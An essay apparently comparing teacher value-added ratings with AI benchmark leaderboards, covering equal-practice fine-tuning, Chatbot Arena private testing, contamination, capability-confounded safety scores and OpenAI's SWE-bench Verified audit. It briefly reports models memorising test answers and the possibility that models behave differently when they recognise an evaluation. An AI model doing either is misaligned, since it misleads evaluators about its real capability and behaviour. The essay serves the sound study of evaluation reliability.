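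*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Hardt and two colleagues, applies the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 models. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the model rankings matched between each pair of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks compared | Tau without practice | Tau after equal practice | Pairs of models in the same order |
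|---|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 | 76% → 88% |
| The two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 | 78% → 92% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 | 62% → 87% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Without practice, the two mathematics tests agreed barely more than two tests chosen at random, so picking a benchmark close to one's own use would not have helped much.

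Agreement alone doesn't show that the new ranking is right, since a shared bias can also make rankings agree. As a further check, Hardt and his colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. The models' ranking on this test, made before any fine-tuning, agreed with the rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78. The fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal a difference that was already there. The agreement was weaker for models already trained to follow instructions, with a tau of 0.51.

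The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and this wide range probably made agreement easier. After equal practice, a single dimension explained 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and models trained with more computation scored higher on it. Much of the harmonized ranking may therefore reflect the advantage of bigger models. A buyer choosing among five leading models of similar size might see much less agreement.

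That buyer may not be able to find out, because some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their models. Many benchmarks also have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) addresses the second problem with a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The method first trains the model on that question to teach it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and the training rewards answers that match the model's most common answer to that question, without using the correct one.

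Wang and Heckel found that this brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, much closer together. The method also depends less on the choice of examples than ordinary fine-tuning does. When they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from four sources, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points with the source. Changing the single example used in their method moved the score by less than 1 point.

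Because the method trains on the test questions, a model might improve only on those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training models on half of a test and scoring them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

They then applied the method to models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. These models had beaten the one they were built from by an average of 27 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared once every model was given equal practice. One model that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's output kept its advantage, which suggests that equal practice doesn't erase every real difference.

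### Equal practice compared with adjusting for earlier scores

Value-added models subtract an estimate of each pupil's head start. Giving AI models equal practice is more like tutoring every pupil until further tutoring makes no difference, then giving the test.

A tester therefore doesn't need to know how much practice each model has already had, which is useful because developers rarely disclose their training data. But the practice has to be long enough. In this invented example, model B is 5 points better than model A when both are fully prepared, but A has already had two units of practice. Each unit adds less than the one before, and practice can add at most 20 points in total.

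| Extra practice for each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 55.0 |
| 1 unit | 69.0 | 67.6 |
| 3 units | 69.9 | 74.0 |

One unit removes most of A's undeserved lead, but the wrong model still ranks first. A value-added model can make a similar error if last year's test measured a pupil's head start badly.

Equal practice should also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. With equal practice before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by underlying quality. This is plausible because a developer gains little from secret practice if everyone will be fully prepared anyway.

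### Publishing the best of many tries

Vote-based leaderboards can give developers unequal access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, which released Llama 4 soon afterward, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs.

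Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because the best score is usually a lucky one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty averages 1.87. The gain in rating points therefore depends on how widely the scores vary.

The paper's simulation leaves unclear how much testing several versions raises the best score. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. The first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions' scores, and the second about 27. LMArena, as the site's operator then called itself, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily.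 It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, since each extends roughly 20 points either way. The gap is consistent with chance, because two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. This result supports both sides. The ratings were not faulty, but a developer allowed to keep the better of two scores could still gain several places by luck.

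Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3 percent of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. Whether the gain in score is deserved depends on how much of it is luck. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring version will on average be about 28 points above the mean, of which about 19 are real and 9 are luck. New votes will remove only the 9 points of luck, so users will still get a version that voters really prefer. But a rival allowed only one try had no chance to find its own best version.

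Even a real gain misleads buyers if the tested version isn't the one they can get. This happened with Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the ranking site LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

Private testing also gives developers users' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fixed amount of fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts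 and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't apply to the site. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results correlate closely with the site's ratings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training on users' prompts helps, but it doesn't show how many places a model gains.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena has, since September 18, 2025, marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps that label. For models listed shortly before their release, developers must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

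The policy still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The new rules address luck and switched versions, but developers that test more versions still have an advantage.

### Test questions seen in training

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Developers look for it by comparing the training data with the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by searching for identical stretches of text, searching for near-duplicates, and assessing whether two tasks mean the same thing.

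The first search alone can easily miss reworded questions. "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5" and "Maria hands out five of her dozen pears" share no long run of words, but a model trained on one has practically seen the other. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such searches can miss paraphrases, and that test material can also reach a model through other datasets derived from the benchmark.

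Outsiders usually can't run these searches because they don't have the training data. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests. They want developers to publish these figures.

As with broken tasks, the order of the models is at risk mainly when some benefit more than others. Suppose a model that would normally solve a share p of the questions has seen a share c of them, chosen at random, and gets all of those right. Its score becomes:

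$$\text{score} = p + c\,(1 - p)$$

If models A and B have both seen the same share, A's lead shrinks to 1 − c times its true size, but A stays ahead. With half the test leaked, a 4-point lead becomes 2 points, which chance can reverse more easily. If only B has seen any questions, it overtakes A once:

$$c > \frac{p_A - p_B}{1 - p_B}$$

If A's true score is 64 percent and B's is 60 percent, B needs to have seen more than 10 percent of the questions to rank above A. If their true scores are 80 and 76 percent, B needs to have seen about 17 percent, because it would have solved more of the leaked questions anyway. Few leading models are as much as 4 points apart. If the true scores are 80 and 79 percent, seeing less than 5 percent of the questions is enough.

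Equal practice on similar questions would not correct this, because it doesn't remove the answers a model has memorized. Testers need new questions, or new versions of the old ones like those Xu and colleagues wrote.

### Safety scores and general capability

Capability can confound a safety ranking. A model needs knowledge to avoid repeating a common falsehood, and it needs to understand a disguised request to refuse it. More capable models may therefore score better on a safety benchmark even if their developers did no extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

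A tester could adjust for capability much as value-added models adjust for last year's scores. The tester fits a line that predicts safety scores from capability scores, then ranks models by how far they are above or below it. Suppose the line is 40 + 0.5 × capability:

| | Capability | Safety score | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 82 | 80 | +2 |
| Model B | 50 | 72 | 65 | +7 |

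A has the higher safety score, but B does better than its capability predicts. A company deciding which model to offer the public should care more about the unadjusted score, because users encounter the model's actual behavior. The score adjusted for capability is more useful to someone asking whether a developer's safety work is succeeding.

The adjustment can also remove too much. If the developers of the most capable models also do the most safety work, adjusting for capability removes part of that work's effect. Koedel and colleagues described the same problem for teachers, whose contribution can be hidden by the adjustment for pupils' backgrounds. Gringras tested only six models, and a line fitted to so few would be very imprecise.

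Capability can also affect safety scores in the other direction. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets. At each stage of training, they measured accuracy and coherence and tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests.

Some models kept using the format of their training questions when they were tested. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model answered many of the harmful requests with a single letter. Such an answer can't help anyone do harm, but the judge model, Llama Guard 3, rated many of these answers unsafe. As the Qwen models' answers became less coherent, the share rated unsafe rose. Fine-tuning had mostly made the model useless, but a tester who looked only at the safety score would have concluded that it had made the model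 dangerous.

Shaik and colleagues saw the opposite, since several of their ways of handling ambiguous answers gave weak models credit for nonsense. A single adjustment for capability would therefore not suit every scorer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' simpler remedy is to measure capability and coherence alongside safety.

They also cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' safeguards. This suggests, though it is an inference, that giving every model the same practice before a safety test could change the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

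Models may also behave differently when they recognize an evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that test results might then not reflect how the models behave in real use.

### A falsification test for leaderboards

Rothstein tested value-added scores by checking whether teachers appeared to affect their students' earlier results, which is impossible. A similar test could be applied to a leaderboard, though this is an inference from his idea, not an established method.

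Developers can't have trained a fixed model on questions that nobody had written yet. If model A leads model B because it is more able, its lead should be about the same on questions published before the models were trained and on similar questions written afterward. The test looks at the difference between the two leads:

$$D = (A_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{old}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

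Suppose A scores 82 percent on the old questions and B scores 78, while on the new ones A scores 70 and B scores 73. D is then 4 − (−3), or 7 points. With 1,000 questions of each kind and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the standard error of D is about 1.9 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a D this large. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error would be about 6 points, and chance could easily produce the same D.

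Like Rothstein's test, this one could raise false alarms. The lead may grow or shrink just because the new questions are harder, and if they cover different subjects, A may simply be weaker in those. The question writers would need to match the two sets closely, perhaps by having people who have seen neither set try both.

The test could also miss real bias. A model that has practiced multiple-choice questions in general will do well on new ones too, so D will be close to zero. A tester can catch this by keeping the same questions and changing the format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1 in the cloze format, which doesn't show the answer options. This suggests that little of the lead came from greater knowledge.

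Goldhaber and Chaplin could study the errors of Rothstein's test only in simulated schools, but people who test AI models can study such errors in real models. They can train copies of some open models on the old questions and measure how often the test detects this training. They can also run the test on pairs of unaltered copies to measure how often it gives a false positive.

A similar check works for vote-based leaderboards, because the number of versions a developer tested privately can't influence how new voters judge the version it released. If ratings fall further after release for developers who tested more versions, the earlier ratings were partly luck. In the example with ten versions, the expected fall is about 9 points. Arena collects votes before and after release and knows how many versions each developer tested, so it could make this comparison from its own records.

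## What happened when decisions were tied to the scores

Economists were still arguing about what value-added scores measured when newspapers began publishing teachers' ratings by name and some school districts began using the scores to decide whom to dismiss and whom to pay more.

### Named ratings in Los Angeles and New York

In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times published ratings of individual teachers, based on test data it had obtained through a public-records request. The US education secretary, Arne Duncan, supported the project, while the local teachers' union was outraged (Sawchuk, *L.A. Times Stirs Controversy With Teacher-Effectiveness Scoring*, 2010). The newspaper assessed more than 6,000 teachers, according to *Student Assessment and Teacher Effectiveness*, by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. It placed each in one of five levels, from "least effective" to "most effective".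 The National Education Policy Center (2018) notes that one teacher, reportedly distraught over a below-average rating, died by suicide.

*Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers* (Briggs and Domingue, 2011) reviewed the *Los Angeles Times* analysis. Under a different statistical model, 60.8 percent of teachers kept the same rating in mathematics and 46.4 percent in reading, according to *L.A. Times teacher rankings deeply flawed, new report finds* (2011), a page by the teachers' union NYSUT. Both figures are well above the 20 percent expected by chance if the five rating levels were equal in size, but changing the model still changed the reading ratings of more than half the teachers.

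Researchers disagree about whether the publication improved teaching. Chalkbeat (2018) reports that Pope found that teachers' value-added scores later improved, most of all for those with the lowest ratings, while Bergman and Hill found no clear improvement. Low scores tend to rise even when teaching doesn't improve. With a stability of 0.3, a teacher 10 points below average would be only about 3 points below it the next year, so researchers have to separate real improvement from this rebound.

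Bergman and Hill found that stronger pupils moved into the classes of higher-rated teachers, but Pope found no such movement. If pupils did move, publishing the scores changed the sorting that a value-added model has to adjust for. Bergman and Hill also found a one-year spike in teacher turnover, according to the part of their article that Ravitch (2018) reposted.

New York City released its teachers' scores in February 2012, and the New York Post called a sixth-grade teacher in Queens the city's worst. Her rating came from the mathematics results of 11 pupils, one more than the minimum for publication, according to ASCD's *Use Caution with Value-Added Measures* (2012). Her pupils were immigrants still learning English, and some had been in her class for only a few months. The chance error in an average of 11 pupils is about 1.5 times as large as in an average of 25, so teachers with small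 classes are more likely to land at either extreme of a citywide list. The data also contained mistakes, such as scores for a teacher who had been on maternity leave that year.

Gary Rubinstein, a teacher, used the release to compare the language arts and mathematics scores of elementary teachers who had taught both subjects to the same pupils in the same year. One teacher scored 97 out of 100 in language arts and 2 in mathematics. Rubinstein's figures suggest a stronger correlation between the two scores than he reports in *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2* (2012), which concludes that there is almost none. The last column below shows what to expect if the scores were unrelated and spread evenly from 0 to 100.

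| Gap between a teacher's two scores | 5,675 New York teachers | Unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 22 points | 33 points |
| 40 points or more | 17% | 36% |
| 60 points or more | about 4% | 16% |
| 70 points or more | about 2% | 9% |

An average gap of 22 points implies a correlation of about 0.5, if the scores followed a bell curve before they were converted to percentiles. Some of that correlation may come from the pupils, who were the same in both subjects. The scores were far from random, but one teacher in six had a gap of at least 40 points, which is too large for a newspaper to publish either score as a measure of how well she teaches.

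### Scores that Houston teachers could not check

Houston's school district used value-added scores to end teachers' employment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's evaluation from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left.

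SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores. The district then used an index to sort teachers into five levels:

$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{value-added score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest level, so −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings. The index was a teacher's distance from average divided by its standard error, so it also depended on how precisely she was measured. A teacher 4 points below average would get −1.6 if the standard error was 2.5 but −2.2 if it was 1.8, and the standard error might be smaller only because she had more pupils.

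SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district did not check the results. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had much more access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too.

The teachers' union and several teachers argued that this violated their constitutional right to due process. Judge Stephen Smith compared them to two air traffic controllers fired over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. In May 2017 Smith let the teachers' due-process claim proceed on similar grounds.

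He dismissed their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable and biased to have any rational connection with effective teaching. He wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Rothstein, an expert for the teachers, had agreed that good evidence linked the scores to teachers' real effects on test results. The decision concerns whether teachers who may lose their jobs can find out if their scores were miscalculated, and it gives little support to the view that noisy scores are unlawful.

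In October 2017 the district settled the case before trial, agreeing to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees (Loewus, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, 2017). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to discuss teacher evaluation.

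In Washington, D.C., the contractor Mathematica miscalculated value-added scores for 2012–13, so 44 of 440 teachers got the wrong rating (Ujifusa, *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, 2014). The district had fired one of the 44 and tried to reinstate that teacher. Half of the wrong ratings were too low and half were too high. A right to appeal would help correct only the low ones, because teachers rated too high have no reason to complain.

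### A score that fell from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, got 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth in 2012–13 and 1 point the next year. Her rating fell from "effective" to "ineffective", although the share of her pupils who met the state's standards had changed little and was about twice the state average. The year after that, she was rated "effective" again. She sued, and in May 2016 Roger McDonough, a New York judge, threw out her low score as "arbitrary and capricious".

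McDonough (2016), in *Matter of Lederman v King*, gives five reasons, including the unexplained drop, the small class and the difficulty of showing growth when pupils already score near the top. One pupil answered 64 of 66 mathematics questions correctly but fell short of the predicted score, which counted against the teacher. McDonough found most persuasive the fixed distribution of ratings, which put 7 percent of teachers in the lowest category every year, whether or not pupils across the state had improved.

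McDonough's finding of bias against teachers with high-achieving pupils is less convincing. The state's expert selected the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier scores were most similar to those of Lederman's pupils. Only 3 of the 100 were rated "ineffective", compared with the 7 percent set for all teachers. McDonough thought the comparison lacked detail, but it does not suggest that such teachers generally did badly.

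The ruling changed only Lederman's own score. New York had already imposed a four-year suspension on using these scores in employment decisions and created an appeal procedure, so McDonough declined to rule on the system as a whole. Education Week (2016) notes that the state used "student growth percentiles", a method related to, but different from, value-added scoring.

### Gains in Washington, D.C.

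The strongest evidence in favor of high stakes comes from Washington, D.C., where the school district introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009–10. Dee and Wyckoff studied its first three years in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015).

IMPACT combined several measures into a score from 100 to 400. For teachers with their own value-added scores, those scores counted for 50 percent, classroom observations for 35 percent, the principal's rating of their contribution to the school for 10 percent and the school's value-added score for 5 percent. But about 83 percent of general-education teachers had no value-added score of their own, and observations made up 75 percent of their results. A school administrator typically observed each teacher three times a year, and a visiting expert did so twice.

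The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175. It warned those between 175 and 249 that it would dismiss them if they did not improve within a year. Teachers who scored at least 350 got a bonus of up to $25,000, and those who did so twice in a row got a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

A simple comparison of teachers with and without a warning would be misleading, because they differed to begin with. Dee and Wyckoff instead compared teachers just below 250 with teachers just above it. The two groups should be almost equally good, but only one was under threat. This method, called regression discontinuity, fits an equation of the form:

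$$Y = \alpha D + f(S) + \theta X + e$$

Y is what happened the next year, S is the teacher's score, and X stands for her other characteristics. D is 1 if she was below the threshold and 0 otherwise, so α measures the jump in Y at the threshold. They examined the 350-point threshold in the same way.

| Incentive | Effect on leaving the district | Effect on the next score of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
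| Threat of dismissal, first year | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |
| Threat of dismissal, second year | Up 11 percentage points, from about 20% | Up 12.6 points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| Chance of a permanent raise | Not clearly different from zero | Up 10.9 points (0.24 standard deviations) |

The threat may have had little effect in the first year because teachers had not yet seen the district carry it out. The district first dismissed teachers for two low ratings in the summer of 2011. A gain of 12.6 points would move a teacher from about the 10th to the 15th percentile.

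More lenient grading probably doesn't explain why teachers under threat improved. Part of the improvement came from pupils' test results, and Dee and Wyckoff found almost the same rise in the visiting experts' ratings as in the principals'. The evidence that the prospect of a raise improved performance is weaker. Teachers who stood to earn one improved on the measures that depend on an observer's judgment but not on value-added scores, and the estimated effect shrank when the comparison included only teachers very close to the threshold.

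Newly hired teachers scored 281 on average in 2011–12, compared with 255 for the teachers who had left the summer before. The true difference was probably smaller, because teachers are more likely to leave after an unlucky year. Even so, the district seems to have found the adequate replacements that Staiger and Rockoff's argument requires.

The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal reviewer of education research, decided that the 2013 working-paper version of Dee and Wyckoff's study did not meet its standards. Reviewers did not have enough information to check whether the teachers compared had been similar beforehand or how many had dropped out of the data. The study is also limited because it measured success mainly by the same score that determined teachers' jobs.

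### No average gain across the states

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, D.C., introduced major reforms of teacher evaluation. Because states started in different years, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues could compare the change in pupils' results in states that had just introduced a reform with the change in states that had not (*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, 2023; journal version 2025).

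They found no average gain. The estimates are precise enough to rule out improvements as small as 0.015 pupil standard deviations in mathematics or 0.009 in English, or a rise of one percentage point in high school graduation or college enrollment. States with designs that were more demanding on paper generally did no better.

This result does not contradict Dee and Wyckoff's as directly as it may seem to. Suppose a difference of one standard deviation between teachers is worth 0.15 pupil standard deviations. If the threat of dismissal raised threatened teachers' effects on test scores by 0.27 of that difference, their pupils would gain about 0.04. If 15 percent of teachers were under threat, the average gain across all pupils would be only 0.006, too small for the national study to detect. Replacing weak teachers might add more, but most places hardly did so:

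| | Washington, D.C. | Most other places |
|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | 15% of teachers in the bottom two categories | Under 1% rated unsatisfactory |
| Dismissal for low ratings | About 4% of teachers a year | Rare |
| Bonuses | Up to $25,000 | Often a few hundred to a thousand dollars, where they existed |
| Observers | Administrators and visiting experts | Overwhelmingly principals |
| Teachers' pay | Large raises in a new contract | No increase linked to the reforms |

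The national study is therefore mainly evidence about what happens when a federal government pushes thousands of districts to adopt such a system, and a poor test of what would happen if districts dismissed many weak beginners. Bleiberg and colleagues point to political opposition, local control of schools, overworked principals, shortages of replacement teachers in many areas, and the lack of extra pay for a less secure job. Teachers reported lower job satisfaction after the reforms.

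Bleiberg and colleagues found gains of about 0.09 pupil standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in English for six systems, including Washington's, that an advocacy group had called exemplary. But the group had chosen them partly because their results were improving, so some gain was almost guaranteed. The Hechinger Report describes about half a dozen states where the reforms worked very well and another half dozen where results fell. With so many states, chance alone would make a few look like successes and a few like failures.

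### Cheating and teaching to the test

Critics had expected high stakes to produce cheating and narrow teaching. In Washington, newspapers reported extensively on alleged cheating, but the most prominent allegations concerned years before IMPACT. Under IMPACT, outside test-security firms found critical violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year. Dee and Wyckoff got practically the same results when they excluded the teachers of those classrooms, and when they excluded all teachers with value-added scores. Undetected cheating therefore can't explain their main findings, though it may have affected some individual ratings.

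Teaching to the test is harder to detect because it breaks no rule. One check is to compare state test scores with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a no-stakes federal test given to samples of pupils. If teachers had drilled pupils for the state test, its scores should have risen more. Bleiberg and colleagues found no average gain on either test. In Los Angeles, Pope also found no evidence that teaching to the test explained the improvement he measured.

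These results are reassuring about the average effect of the reforms. But most states attached weak consequences to the scores, so the results are less informative about schools where jobs were at risk.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI kept from the original SWE-bench after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three experts checking each one. For a year and a half after its release in August 2024, developers reported scores on it when they announced new models. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed the score among their headline results, and that trade journalists treated it as evidence that a model was ready for business use.

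By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82, all of which had passed the earlier review.

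Those 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best models had almost reached that score. The number of faulty tasks may be higher, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Tasks with tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among those o3 passed.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

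OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which shows that they had seen some of the material in training. It doesn't show which model benefited most, so it is unclear whether the ranking was wrong as well as the scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

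Benchmark scores have had their clearest documented effect on what developers advertise. There seem to be few documented cases in which a model's rank changed a particular purchase, release or rule. The survey of technology executives that Ganhotra cites shows that buyers consult benchmark scores, but it doesn't show what they would have bought without them. OpenAI says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The benchmark may therefore have influenced safety decisions, but in its account OpenAI doesn't mention any release that it allowed or delayed because of a score.

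### From teachers' scores to models' scores

Applying these lessons to models requires inference. The Houston decision protects public employees and does not cover companies on a private leaderboard, but the practical reason for letting people check scores applies to both. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public. However, publishing them also put the answers where developers gather training data. A tester could avoid this by keeping the questions private and letting an independent auditor inspect them, along with the responses and the scoring.

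Correcting a mistake is easier on an ordinary benchmark than it was in Houston, because one model's score doesn't depend on another's. But on a vote-based leaderboard, all the ratings are calculated together, so removing faulty votes for one model can change other models' ratings. Developers have little reason to report that their model wrongly passed a safety test, just as no teacher would appeal a rating that was too high, so someone else has to check the passes.

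High stakes affected the two kinds of score differently. In Washington, teachers whose jobs were at risk seem to have taught better, and visiting experts saw the improvement. Developers competing on SWE-bench Verified also built better coding models, but a model's score could rise without any improvement in its coding, even if nobody meant to cheat, because the answers were in public code. State tests usually have new questions each year, while SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500.

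Washington's results may also be partly due to its use of several measures. Dee and Wyckoff cite an experiment in Nashville that offered teachers up to $15,000 based only on their pupils' test results and had no detectable effect. But Washington also threatened dismissal, paid more and provided coaching, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

When a ranking combines several measures, each one's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary, so some measures may matter little. Suppose value-added scores have a weight of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8, while observations have a weight of 35 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two are uncorrelated, value-added scores account for about 89 percent of the variation in their weighted sum. A composite index of AI benchmarks likewise gives extra influence to the tests on which models'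 scores vary most.

The measures also need to be independent. Houston's teachers alleged that the district told supervisors to bring their observation ratings into line with value-added scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the observations added little information beyond the scores. Coding benchmarks can have a similar problem. Ganhotra reports that Anthropic's own checks flagged possible memorization on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version, so averaging all three would not remove any advantage a model gained from having seen the answers.

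## How reliable a ranking must be before it decides deployment or certification

A school district that dismisses teachers who score below a cutoff will make some mistakes wherever it sets the cutoff, and so will a regulator that approves AI models that score above one. Whether the scores are reliable enough therefore depends on how many mistakes of each kind they cause and how much harm each kind does.

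### Error rates for teachers

*Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models* (Schochet and Chiang, 2010), a report for the research arm of the US Department of Education, estimates how often districts would misjudge upper elementary teachers. In the report's setup, a district compares each teacher with the district average and uses a statistical test to decide whether the difference is too large to be chance. The district makes a false fail if it flags a teacher who is really average, and a false pass if it overlooks a teacher who is worse than average by an amount it considers important.

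With one year of data, a district is likely to flag about 35 percent of average teachers as unusually weak and miss about 35 percent of the weak teachers it is looking for. With three years of data, both error rates are still likely to be about 25 percent.

A simplified version of the rule shows how the rates fall as data accumulate. Suppose the district is looking for teachers who are D points below average, and it flags anyone who scores more than D/2 below. The two error rates are then equal:

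$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D\sqrt{n}}{2\,SE}\right)$$

SE is the standard error of one year's score, n is the number of years, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. An error rate of 35 percent after one year means SE is about 1.3 times D. The formula then gives 25 percent after three years, which matches Schochet and Chiang's figure. The other rows below extend the calculation, assuming that teachers' true effects don't change.

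| Years of data | Each error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 18 | 5% |

If a district uses three years of data and flags only 5 percent of average teachers, it will overlook about 62 percent of the weak ones.

Schochet and Chiang also calculated error rates for all the teachers a district could misclassify, including those far from average. These overall rates are lower, about 20 percent with one year of data and 10 percent with three, because the district would rarely misclassify extreme cases. In the simplified version, it would overlook a teacher 2D below average only 12 percent of the time after one year and 2 percent after three. Ratings of whole schools contain less error than ratings of teachers.

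These rates count only chance error and leave out any bias from how schools assign pupils.

### Where 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 come from

Researchers often call a measure acceptable if its reliability reaches 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90. The best-known source for these thresholds is *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition, he considered 0.70 enough for early research and 0.80 enough for most basic research. For important decisions about individuals, he wanted at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.

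Nunnally pointed out that even at a reliability of 0.90, the typical error is almost a third of the scores' standard deviation (√0.1, or 0.32). This is a good reason to be strict about decisions that affect individuals, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 0.90 instead of 0.85 or 0.93. Nunnally also changed his own thresholds after the 1967 edition, in which he accepted 0.50 or 0.60 for early research.

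The table below shows the mistakes to expect at different levels of reliability, assuming that true values and errors both follow bell curves. The middle column shows how many of the teachers or models ranked in the top fifth truly belong there.

| Reliability | Top fifth who truly belong there | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 67% |
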